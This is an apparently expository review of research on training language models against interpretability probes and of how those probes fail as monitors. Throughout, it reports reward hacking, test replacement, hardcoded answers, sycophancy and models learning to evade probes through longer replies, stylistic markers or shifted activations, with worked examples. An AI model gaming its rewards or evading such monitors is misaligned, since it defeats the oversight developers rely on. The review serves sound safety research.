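The probe loss penalises harmful replies without specifying what the model should write instead. At the selected checkpoints, training with updated probes produced explicit refusals in at most 1% of replies to harmful prompts. Some replies, like the dessert recipe, reinterpreted the request as a harmless one. Others, such as a program with invented functions, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. A large share of replies, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text. One reply to a request for fake customer reviews was an introduction followed by the numbers from 1 to 61.

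*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which appears to describe an earlier version of these experiments, emphasises the reinterpreted requests. Given the later breakdown, "natural" seems a generous description. Even coherent replies could have an inappropriate tone. When the request concerned suicide, some cheerfully praised the topic before offering advice on supporting a person in distress. A harmfulness rating close to zero does not distinguish any of these replies from a clear refusal that gives reasons.

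The problem had little effect on ordinary use. The trained models refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 1 to 2% before training. Llama's instruction-following score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with updated probes, although the test had only 100 prompts. In the honesty experiments, the replies stayed coherent and on topic.

The gains were also fragile. After further fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The original Llama, with its normal safety training, stayed at about 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest that the new training overrode the small set of added weights, but they did not test this. They also caution that attacks optimised against this kind of defence can defeat it.

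### Two ways of training against toxicity

Wehner and Fritz compared two ways of using a toxicity probe to train Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training. Only one method passed a gradient through the probe.

In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe chose the least toxic reply, y⁺, and the most toxic one, y⁻, and the model then learned from these pairs by DPO, with the loss

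−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss depends only on how likely the model is to write each reply. The probe does its work before training starts, on the original model's activations, so the model cannot reduce the loss by shifting its activations unless its outputs also change.

The second method was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce toxic comments. It simulates training on unfiltered web text, where a developer may want the information without the tone. The loss was

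−log π(text) + λ × p(toxic)

where p(toxic) is a fixed probe's estimate from the current activations and λ = 1. This time the gradient did pass through the probe.

The table shows the share of toxic replies to 100 new comments and the AUROC of three kinds of probe after training. The unused probes were fitted on separate data before training and played no part in it. About 23% of the original model's replies were toxic.

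| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Unused probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chose pairs | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chose pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes chose pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
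| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

With DPO, toxicity remained easier to detect when probes chose the pairs than when a text classifier did. With supervised fine-tuning, detection was good with or without the penalty, so the probe brought no such advantage. The probes used in the penalty did slightly worse than if they had been left out of it, while refitted probes did about as well or better. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning mainly lowered all the scores without changing their order, which is the common shift described above.

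The penalty also had little effect on behaviour, reducing toxic replies by three in 100, well within the sampling error. Other trials raised λ from 1 to as much as 1,000 and combined ten probes in different ways. Toxicity in these trials ranged from 32 to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty, and a stronger penalty did not reliably lower it.

The design of the supervised experiment makes evasion almost unavoidable. The first part of the loss rewards the model for predicting a toxic comment, while the second penalises toxic activations on the same comment. Because the text is fixed, the model cannot satisfy both by writing something else, but it can do so by predicting the toxic words from activations that the probe no longer classifies as toxic. Libon and colleagues' models, by contrast, could escape the penalty by writing different replies.

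Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserved detection because choosing between replies by probe score encourages the model to keep the features that the probe uses. But the DPO loss is the same whether a probe or a classifier chose the pairs, and it has no term for the activations. Alternatively, the classifier, which also supplied the labels for measuring AUROC, may have removed the most obvious toxic replies when it chose the pairs. The remaining toxic replies would then be closer to its threshold and harder for any probe to separate.

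The difference may also be partly chance, because each result comes from a single run. If the AUROCs came from the same 100 replies as the toxicity rates, the classifier-trained model provided only 11 toxic examples, and the AUROC of 0.770 would have a standard error of about 0.09.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of GPT-2, offers a more concrete reason why toxicity can remain decodable after DPO. Each GPT-2 layer adds a sum of fixed vectors vᵢ to the activation x, with strengths that depend on x·kᵢ, where kᵢ is another fixed vector. Some of the vᵢ make toxic words more likely. DPO reduced the average toxicity of the model's outputs from 0.453 to 0.208 but left these vectors almost unchanged. Instead, many tiny weight changes across the layers shifted x so that x·kᵢ fell for the toxic vectors, making them less active.

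The activations shifted here too, as in the experiments with fixed probes, but this time the text improved because the shift affected quantities that the model uses to choose its words. The later *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) finds that four groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B together lower the activation's component along a toxicity probe during DPO. A probe score can therefore fall with or without a real change in behaviour.

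## Using a probe score as the reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use a probe's score as the reward without passing a gradient through the probe. Changing how the generator represents the same text then doesn't directly increase the reward, but a text that the probe scores too highly still gets a high reward.

### What the policy gradient does with the score

If the score s(y) depends only on the text y, only the first term of the earlier equation for the average score remains. It follows from the identity ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y):

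∇E[s] = Σ s(y) ∇π(y) = E[ s(y) ∇log π(y) ]

A language model writes one token at a time, so log π(y) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the score of the whole text. It doesn't use the probe's weights or the embedding, so it would be identical if a person had given the text that score.

For example, suppose a generator writes reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, and a single weight sets the log-odds of B. The gradient of log π is then 0.8 for B and −0.2 for A. If A scores 1 and B scores 3, the average gradient is

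0.2 × 3 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.32

so training makes B more likely. If both scores rise by 10, the result is still 0.32, because only the difference between the texts matters. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, builds this in. It samples a group of texts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each text's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the text's advantage, which replaces the score in the update.

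When a gradient passes through a probe, a model can reduce its loss by shifting all its activations so that every score falls together. When the probe score is the reward instead, this shift doesn't help, because the differences between scores within each group stay the same.

Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the remaining ways to raise the reward by altering activations. For example, rotating a model's activations and adjusting the weights that read them can leave the probability of every text unchanged. A probe on the model's own activations might then give meaningless scores, but a probe on a frozen copy would score every text as before, so the rotation could not change the reward.

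If the probe reads the model being trained instead of a frozen one, training that makes some texts more likely can also shift the model's activations, even though no gradient directly targets that shift.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT with rewards from small attention probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as facts. Attention probes are more flexible than linear probes, so the results support linear-probe rewards only by analogy.

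To get labels, the researchers had the original model write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from about 77,000 answers, checked them with web search and found 23% unsupported. The original model then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69.4% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

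The researchers fitted four probes to these labels. One finds claims in a text and another estimates whether each claim is false. The other two grade corrections and retractions, and only these two supply rewards. During training, the model proposed how to handle a flagged claim and received

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original model graded legibility and relevance from the text itself, so an unreadable correction earned little even if the probe scored it highly. Because retractions are easier than corrections, the researchers added a term that kept the ratio of corrections to retractions close to 60:40. The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model. Computing rewards for the first 300 of about 360 training steps cost roughly $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

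The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. It sampled 32 ways of handling each flagged claim and used the probes to choose among them. The 58% reduction has three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in its ordinary writing | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into an answer prevent later false claims | 35 |
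| Corrections and retractions resolve existing false claims, minus any new errors | 13 |

Without the monitoring system, the trained model achieves only the 10 points. Much of the 35 does not depend on training. In a post about the study, Prasad and colleagues report that the original model achieved an in-context reduction of 24.9% when the system inserted its corrections and retractions.

The 10-point improvement does not seem to come from vaguer answers. The trained model averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, down from 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, while its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by one point or less.

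Gemini labelled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools for both. Because Gemini looks claims up, its grading can still expose texts that fool the probes but not Gemini. However, if Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of claim, the probes will have been trained to score it highly, and the final count will not include it as an error. The researchers checked samples of the labels by hand, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

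### Texts that fool the probe and activations that move

In the same post, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". They ran the reward probes on the original model's activations and on the trained model's, and used each set of scores to select among 32 corrections and retractions. The success rates were almost the same, so training had not changed the activations enough to disrupt the probes' ranking. This test used a single training run.

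The activations stayed readable, so a developer can run the probes without keeping a second model in memory. But this is weak evidence that representations are hard to change. The probes read a frozen copy during training, so a change in representation could not have earned any reward.

There is also a good argument that removing the gradient only delays the problem. Reinforcement learning is designed to find high-reward behaviour without a gradient that leads to it. For example, training on mathematics can turn solutions that a model once found rarely into its usual ones. Texts that fool the probe can become common in the same way, because the algorithm reinforces whatever earns a high reward. Slower training may even have a disadvantage. A direct gradient might quickly suppress a behaviour that the probe detects, but a weaker signal leaves it in place for longer, so the model has more time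 to find versions that the probe misses.

These arguments concern different failures. With a frozen copy, the model cannot raise its reward by changing its activations, however long training lasts, but it can still do so by writing texts that the probe scores too highly. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might defeat their safeguards. The risk depends on how often the original model writes such texts, how much extra reward they earn, how strong the KL penalty is and how long training lasts.

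### How common a missed behaviour can become

If β is the weight of the KL penalty and r(y) is the reward, the best possible generator has the same form as in the image experiments:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the original model π₀ shows some bad behaviour with probability p. The probe misses it, and it earns one unit more reward than everything else the model writes. After training to the optimum, its odds are

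p/(1 − p) × exp(1/β)

With p = 1/10,000 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 22,026, so the odds are 2.2 and the behaviour appears in 69% of samples. With β = 0.2, the exponential is 148 and the behaviour appears in 1.5% of samples.

| Penalty weight β | Final share if the behaviour began at 1 in 10,000 | Final share if it began at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 2.2% |
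| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.0007% |

A rise from 1 in 10,000 to 69% makes the behaviour about 6,900 times as common. Best-of-n would need at least 6,900 samples per prompt to achieve the same increase. Here, halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes a rare failure the usual output.

A behaviour that starts with probability p reaches half of all samples when its extra reward is β log((1 − p)/p). This is 9.2β for a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 and 13.8β for one that starts at 1 in 1,000,000, so making a behaviour 100 times rarer raises the extra reward it needs by only half.

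A stronger penalty also limits real improvements. A good behaviour that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and earns one extra unit of reward will also end at 1.5% if β = 0.2. The penalty favours good behaviour over bad only if the bad behaviour starts out rarer or earns less.

The formula describes the optimum of training, but a real run may stop long before reaching it. Training also can't reinforce a behaviour until the model has produced it. In the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) sampled 256 texts at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 texts per run. If training did not change its probability, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 texts would appear about ten times in a run, and one that occurs in 1 in 1,000,000 would have only about a 10% chance of appearing at all. The real chances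 can be higher, because reinforcing one text also makes similar texts more likely. Still, a short run may look safe only because the model has not yet produced the texts that the probe misses.

Wong and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. Under the formula, a missed behaviour that starts in 1 in 10,000 samples needs an extra reward of only 0.009 to reach half of all samples. Training algorithms often rescale the reward and average the penalty over tokens, so the 0.009 figure is only approximate in practice. But with a penalty this weak, the length of the run and the probe's errors probably matter more than the penalty.

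### A linear probe as the only reward

A Stanford course project shows that a model can quickly learn to exploit a linear probe. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a game where players combine three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check each answer exactly.

A logistic-regression probe fitted to the activation at the end of the model's reasoning separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.98 on new problems. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The model was then trained for another 100 steps with the probe's estimated probability of a correct answer as the only reward.

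| Training step | Average probe score | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 percentage points as the score approached its maximum. A second run, starting from a less trained version of the model, reached the same score while accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

The probe had partly learned the style of correct answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stylistic marker, such as "step by step", "therefore" and claims to have verified the result. In the model before probe training, 15% of texts contained at least three kinds, and the number of kinds in a text had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every text contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. In one typical failure, the model had to write an expression equal to 25 and answered (62 − 58)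 × (89 − 68), which is 84.

This small study used one task, one model of half a billion parameters and one run from each starting point. The researchers also replaced the encoder with the latest version of the model in each round, so it was not truly frozen, and some of the rise in the probe's score may come from changes in the activations. However, an exact program measured the fall in accuracy, and the change in style is visible in the texts, so at least part of the failure does not depend on the changing encoder.

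Yeung and Ramaswamy also claim that training gave the probe's direction a causal effect it had lacked. After the first run, accuracy was 25.3% when steering along that direction, 17.0% when steering along a random direction, and 23.7% without steering. Most of the 8.3-point gap between the two directions therefore came from the random direction lowering accuracy. With 97 test cases, this is weak evidence that the model had begun to use the probe's direction.

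In another experiment, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer could then earn more than a correct one only if the probe scored the correct one below 0.1. The model did not collapse. Its first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% when the program supplied the whole reward, but the difference was not significant in the more conservative of two tests. The method is safe mainly because it includes an exact checker, which is unavailable for most tasks where developers would want a probe as the reward.

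Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose keeping the program's reward and subtracting the average probe score of the other samples for the same prompt. This cannot change the average update. The subtracted score does not depend on the sample y being rewarded, and the average of ∇log π(y) is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their product also averages to zero. The probe could help only by making the updates less noisy, and they did not test whether it does.

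### Longer replies and shifting activations

A probe's sensitivity to length can be even easier to exploit than its sensitivity to style. Wong and colleagues first tried logistic-regression probes that read either the average activation or the last token's activation. They found both very sensitive to reply length, and the model easily evaded them as its replies grew longer during training. They describe this as an early finding and give no figures.

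Averaging token scores over a reply dilutes the signal, as it did with attacks inside very long prompts. If 50 tokens of a reply show a forbidden behaviour and score +4 each, while all other tokens score −1, a probe with a cutoff at zero misses the behaviour in any reply longer than 250 tokens. If the model loses reward whenever the probe fires, these longer replies get more reward, so training makes them more common.

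For their main experiments, the researchers switched to attention probes that take the highest value across their attention heads. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the real tests with its own. A reply earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the probe flagged it. In most runs, the model still learned to exploit the loophole.

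The researchers compared this probe with artificial monitors whose only errors were random. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and earns more, at 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and an honest attempt earns 0.65. Yet even this monitor prevented cheating at least as well as the real probe. The model can't learn to exploit random errors, but a real probe tends to miss the same kinds of text every time, so the model can learn to produce them and earn the full 3.5 points.

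The probe read the activations of the model being trained. To see how the model evaded it, the researchers scored the same texts again using the original model's activations. At first, the model cheated in ways that the probe missed with either model's activations. After cheating had become common, the activations also changed, and the probe scored the same text an average of 0.24 lower with the trained model's activations than with the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

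Activations can therefore shift away from a probe even when no gradient passes through it. The policy gradient does not directly reward this shift, but it may encourage it indirectly. Training makes low-scoring texts more likely, possibly by strengthening the activations that lead to them, which would also lower the scores of other texts. In Fel and colleagues' earlier runs, a probe on the changing model did as well as one on a saved copy, but those runs were much shorter, which may be why the shift did not appear.

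Stronger penalties based on the probe score reduced cheating but made the activations shift more. With a double penalty proportional to the score, 40% of the runs ended up writing only wrong answers. When the researchers instead dropped flagged texts from the update, the activations did not shift. Dropping a text removes any reward for cheating in it without creating an incentive to lower the scores of the remaining texts. However, the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe missed.

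Results on two other tasks were mixed. In medical conversations, the model learned to agree with patients' incorrect suggestions. The combination of dropping flagged replies, lowering the probe's threshold and using easier questions cut this behaviour by 22.4 percentage points, to about the rate in a version of the task without the loophole. In short biographies, the model learned to invent facts, and the same changes reduced this by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68% of biographies with invented facts in data collected beforehand, but only about 30% of those the model produced during training.

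### Filtering out padded reasoning

Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, combined this kind of filter with a frozen encoder. They wanted to stop reasoning models from writing more steps after finding the answer. They interrupted the original model's reasoning after each step, asked for a final answer, and labelled every step after the first correct answer as padding. They then fitted an attention probe to these labels and ran it on a frozen copy of the original model during training.

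The filter sets the reward to zero for any text whose average padding score exceeds a threshold. It also sets that text's advantage to zero, so the text does not directly affect the update. For example, if two of eight answers to a problem are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 under ordinary GRPO. If the filter flags one of them as padded, its advantage becomes 0 and the other's rises to 2.65. If it flags both, all eight rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

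The table compares models trained with and without the filter. The padding columns show the percentage of answers that the filter's probe flagged at a stricter threshold than the filter uses. For tool use, they show the average percentage of planning blocks flagged.

| Task | Padding without filter | Padding with filter | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.6 | 0.0 | 77.8 | 83.0 |
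| Programming | 26.7 | 7.6 | 21.4 | 18.3 |
| Tool use | 52.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| General knowledge | 1.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 62.4 |

Parekh and Goyal describe these results as reductions of 11 to 100%, but the 100% is a drop from three flagged answers out of 500 to none. In general knowledge, the number fell from eight to four. The change in tool use is small for a test with 68 tasks, so only the programming result is clearly larger than chance would explain.

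Ratings by GPT-4.1, which did not see the probe's scores, support that result. It rated 49 of 100 programming answers as free of padding without the filter and 73 of 100 with it. The effect was weaker when a judge compared pairs of answers and chose the one with more padding for its length. The judge picked the unfiltered model's answer in 57% of programming pairs, against 50% expected by chance. A length penalty made the programming answers shorter but raised the share that the probe flagged to 37.4%, so the filter did more than favour short answers.

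The effect of filtering on programming ability is uncertain. The paper reports a gain from 30% to 37%, but this compares the best accuracy each model reached during training, when answers were sampled randomly. The table shows results for the final models when they always choose the most likely token. In that test, the filtered model solved 24 of 131 problems and the unfiltered one solved 28, a difference that could easily be chance.

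However, the filter could make learning harder, because padding is more common in correct answers. Among the unfiltered model's programming answers, about 33% of the third with the highest padding scores were correct, compared with 9% of the lowest third. About 42% of that model's answers scored above the threshold used in training, so applying the filter to them would discard a large share of the correct ones.

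If a model never reaches the correct answer, none of its steps count as padding, however repetitive they are, so a model can appear less padded by solving fewer problems. The filtered model solved only four fewer programming problems, which could explain at most about 3 points of the 19-point fall in padding. The comparison also uses only one training run with the filter and one without, so some of the remaining difference may come from ordinary variation between runs.

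## Telling when a probe has failed, and keeping an independent check

A rising probe score looks the same whether the outputs are improving or the generator is exploiting the probe's errors. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment with number puzzles, accuracy fell while the score rose, and only an exact checker detected the drop. Most tasks have no exact checker, so developers need another measure of quality that the probe's errors do not affect.

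### Monitoring a training run

The developer first chooses a way of labelling outputs that shares neither data nor a grader with the probe. If Gemini labelled the probe's training examples, for instance, people or a different model should judge the generator's outputs. The labels should also cover everything users need from an output, not just harmlessness. Some of Libon and colleagues' models wrote harmless nonsense, which scores well if harmlessness is all that is measured.

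At regular checkpoints, the developer labels the quality of a small random sample of current outputs without looking at their probe scores. A sample of the highest-scoring outputs helps find errors but does not give the average quality. The developer plots average quality against the average probe score and against the KL divergence from the original generator. For a language model, the average of log π(y) − log π₀(y) over the sampled outputs estimates this divergence, where π is the current generator and π₀ is the original. Training should stop when the score keeps rising but quality does not. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reports that in training on human preferences, the training reward usually keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline, often because the answers have become long and confident without being more helpful.

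If the score is a probability, its average should also match the share of positive labels. In the number puzzles, the probe's average score at step 60 implied that 95% of answers were correct, but only 39% were.

Small samples make it hard to see when quality stops rising. With 200 labels per checkpoint and an accuracy near 55%, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 5 points. In the number puzzles, accuracy fell from 57% to 53% by step 30 and to 39% by step 60, so 200 labels would probably have been too few to detect the early drop but enough to detect the later one. A rule that stops training only after a clear fall therefore stops it too late. A stricter rule, which continues training only while quality is clearly rising, would have ended this run at step 30 but would also end some runs that are improving slowly. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint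 removes some noise, because prompts differ in difficulty.

Choosing the checkpoint that scores highest also inflates the estimate of its quality. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and the developer labels 200 separate outputs from each, the highest scorer will look about 7 points better than it is, on average. Labelling new outputs from the chosen checkpoint corrects this.

### Over-optimisation curves

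Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. They studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two replies people would prefer. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled up to 90,000 pairs of replies, which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one.

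Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in true reward, as measured by the large model, was close to

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how strongly the errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gain is 1, the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples, the gain is back to zero.

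With the same coefficients, the curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e³, or about 20, where the KL divergence is about 400. The fitted coefficients differ between methods, so these numbers only illustrate the shapes of the curves. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the outputs and to over-optimise them. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more similar when true reward was plotted against the smaller model's score, which is a reason to plot true reward against both KL and that score.

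Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at the start, so it cannot be right near there. A KL penalty acted much like early stopping, because true reward depended only on the KL divergence reached, but they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

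If errors were normally distributed, as in the earlier model, β would be about zero, so a decline suggests another cause, such as rare large errors.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for reply length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

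Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the highest achievable reward depends on the number of labels. In their theoretical model, each possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

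where p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If 2p = 1, for example, 5,000 comparisons cannot support any further gain once K exceeds about 8.5. Labels also have sharply diminishing returns. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only 40%.

A model with 70 billion parameters, rather than people, supplied the preference labels, and the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest true reward rose roughly with √log M. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish them. The researchers added labels by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so part of the benefit may come from more varied prompts rather than more labels. They reweighted or selected existing replies instead of training a generator.

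These curves may not apply to linear probes. Aouad and colleagues trained every weight in their reward models, whereas a probe has only w and b to fit, so it can need far fewer labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models were little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, while Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy probe worked well with about 400 training examples. But more labels cannot correct errors that come from the encoder, so extra labels may also stop helping sooner.

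When the probe reads the generator's own activations, the curves can fail completely, because KL measures only changes in the outputs and the score can improve while d stays at zero. Developers therefore have to measure the curve for their own probe and training method rather than borrow a stopping point from these studies.

### Three kinds of failure

Once the probe's score no longer tracks quality, the developer needs to find out what has gone wrong with the probe. This requires labelled examples of both classes from the current generator, half for fitting a new probe and half for testing. On the test half, the developer measures the old probe's accuracy at its old cutoff, the old probe's AUROC and the new probe's AUROC.

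**When the cutoff is out of date**, the old probe's accuracy falls but its AUROC stays high. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six language models with safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples and applied the same probes to the same prompts. Over 72 comparisons, the AUROC was still between 0.750 and 0.995, but accuracy at the old cutoff was 60% or less in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower the further the average score had moved (rank correlation −0.80).

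The AUROCs are probably somewhat too high, because the probes were tested on the same prompts used to fit them. In the Llama models, some AUROCs reached 0.997 after fine-tuning, while the original models scored at most 0.973 on held-out prompts.

Lee and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which is to set a new cutoff. They set it using only harmless prompts, which are easier to collect, and accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Classifying every prompt as harmful would have scored 67%, because two thirds of the test prompts were harmful.

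Harmless examples are enough to reset the cutoff only if both classes shift by the same amount. Suppose harmless prompts average −2 and harmful ones +2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 0. After fine-tuning, the averages are −6 and −4.5. The harmless prompts have moved by −4, so the developer moves the cutoff to −4, which catches only 31% of harmful prompts. A cutoff halfway between the new averages catches 77%, but finding it requires labelled harmful examples too.

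**The direction is out of date.** Here the old probe's AUROC falls, but a new probe works. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review, describes an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues. A model had to write Python functions and could see the test case that would decide its reward. Because of a length penalty, hardcoding the expected answer earned the most reward. During training, the AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe fitted to examples from the task itself detected hardcoding with an AUROC of 1.00.

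Some of the low figures come from general deception probes fitted after training, so refitting on the old kind of data did not help. The new probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour that has appeared. It also needs the same checks for correlates as before, because hardcoded functions look different from real solutions and a word count might detect them just as well.

It is also debatable whether the old probes were wrong. After training, the model called hardcoding acceptable in 45 to 65% of its responses, compared with 10 to 40% before. If deception means presenting something as acceptable while internally representing it as unacceptable, a lower deception score may partly reflect a real change in the model, even though the probes still failed to detect cheating.

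**The concept is no longer linearly decodable.** In this case, the new linear probe fails as well. The developer should first rule out a shortage of labels by repeating the procedure on the original model, with the same texts and the same number of examples. If a probe works there, the texts and labels are adequate and the difference lies in the trained model's activations. If it fails there too, neither model's activations may separate the new outputs well. The developer should also try other layers and token positions, and then a nonlinear probe. If the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is still present in another form.

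The new probe should be trained from scratch after the generator's training has stopped, because in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment only a classifier trained this way recovered some of the hidden information.

Running the same texts through the original and trained models also shows how much of a probe's failure comes from changes in the model's activations and how much from changes in the text. The review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for writing harmful text that evaded a probe. When they ran identical texts through both models, about 30% of the evasion remained. The rest came from changes in the text.

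With a frozen encoder, the probe can get worse only if the outputs change. Changing the cutoff can help if all the new outputs score higher than before, and refitting the probe's direction can help if the outputs now differ from each other in other ways. But if the encoder gives good and bad outputs nearly the same embedding, refitting the probe on new labels won't separate them, and the developer needs a different encoder.

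### A working probe and unchanged behaviour

A new probe with a high AUROC shows that the model's activations still distinguish two kinds of text, not that the model has stopped producing the bad kind. Lee and colleagues' fine-tuned models refused almost no harmful requests, yet harmful and harmless prompts stayed easy to separate. Three base models without safety training separated the prompts almost as well (0.907 to 0.944) as their safety-trained versions (0.946 to 0.976), so the models had apparently learned the distinction before safety training.

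A developer who trains against a probe therefore needs to measure both how often bad outputs occur, according to independent labels, and how well a new probe detects those that remain. Both measurements matter because, with Libon and colleagues' fixed probes, harmfulness stayed easy to decode even though the models kept writing harmful replies. If training removes nearly all bad outputs, there may be too few left to measure a new probe's AUROC, and examples written by other models are only a partial substitute.

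### Whether to train against probes at all

Probes are interpretability tools, which read a network's internals to find out what it is doing. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes his argument that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tool that reads that process. Developers use the tool to detect misbehaviour, and he argues that training on it teaches the model to defeat it, so they lose the tool when they most need it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had similarly argued in 2022 that penalising detected bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect.

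The dispute began to matter in practice as companies started to offer such training. Goodfire's *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability to predict what a model would learn from each training example and then change what it learns. In July 2026, the company announced a private test of a training platform and showed the platform reproducing the probe rewards from Prasad and colleagues' work on hallucinations.

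Researchers who want more work on these methods note that all alignment training relies on imperfect measures. Judging only final outputs also teaches a model to satisfy the judge. Some goals may be easier to specify from a model's internals, such as good behaviour that doesn't depend on the model recognising a test. Interpretability includes many tools, so a nonlinear probe could still work after a linear one failed. Developers do not yet have lie detectors they can fully trust, so it is unclear how much they would lose by training against them.

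Critics reply that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it does harm. If a method appears to stop a model from cheating, and no trusted detector remains to check, companies may assume that it worked. Experiments showing that some probes survive training do not address this argument, because it is about incentives.

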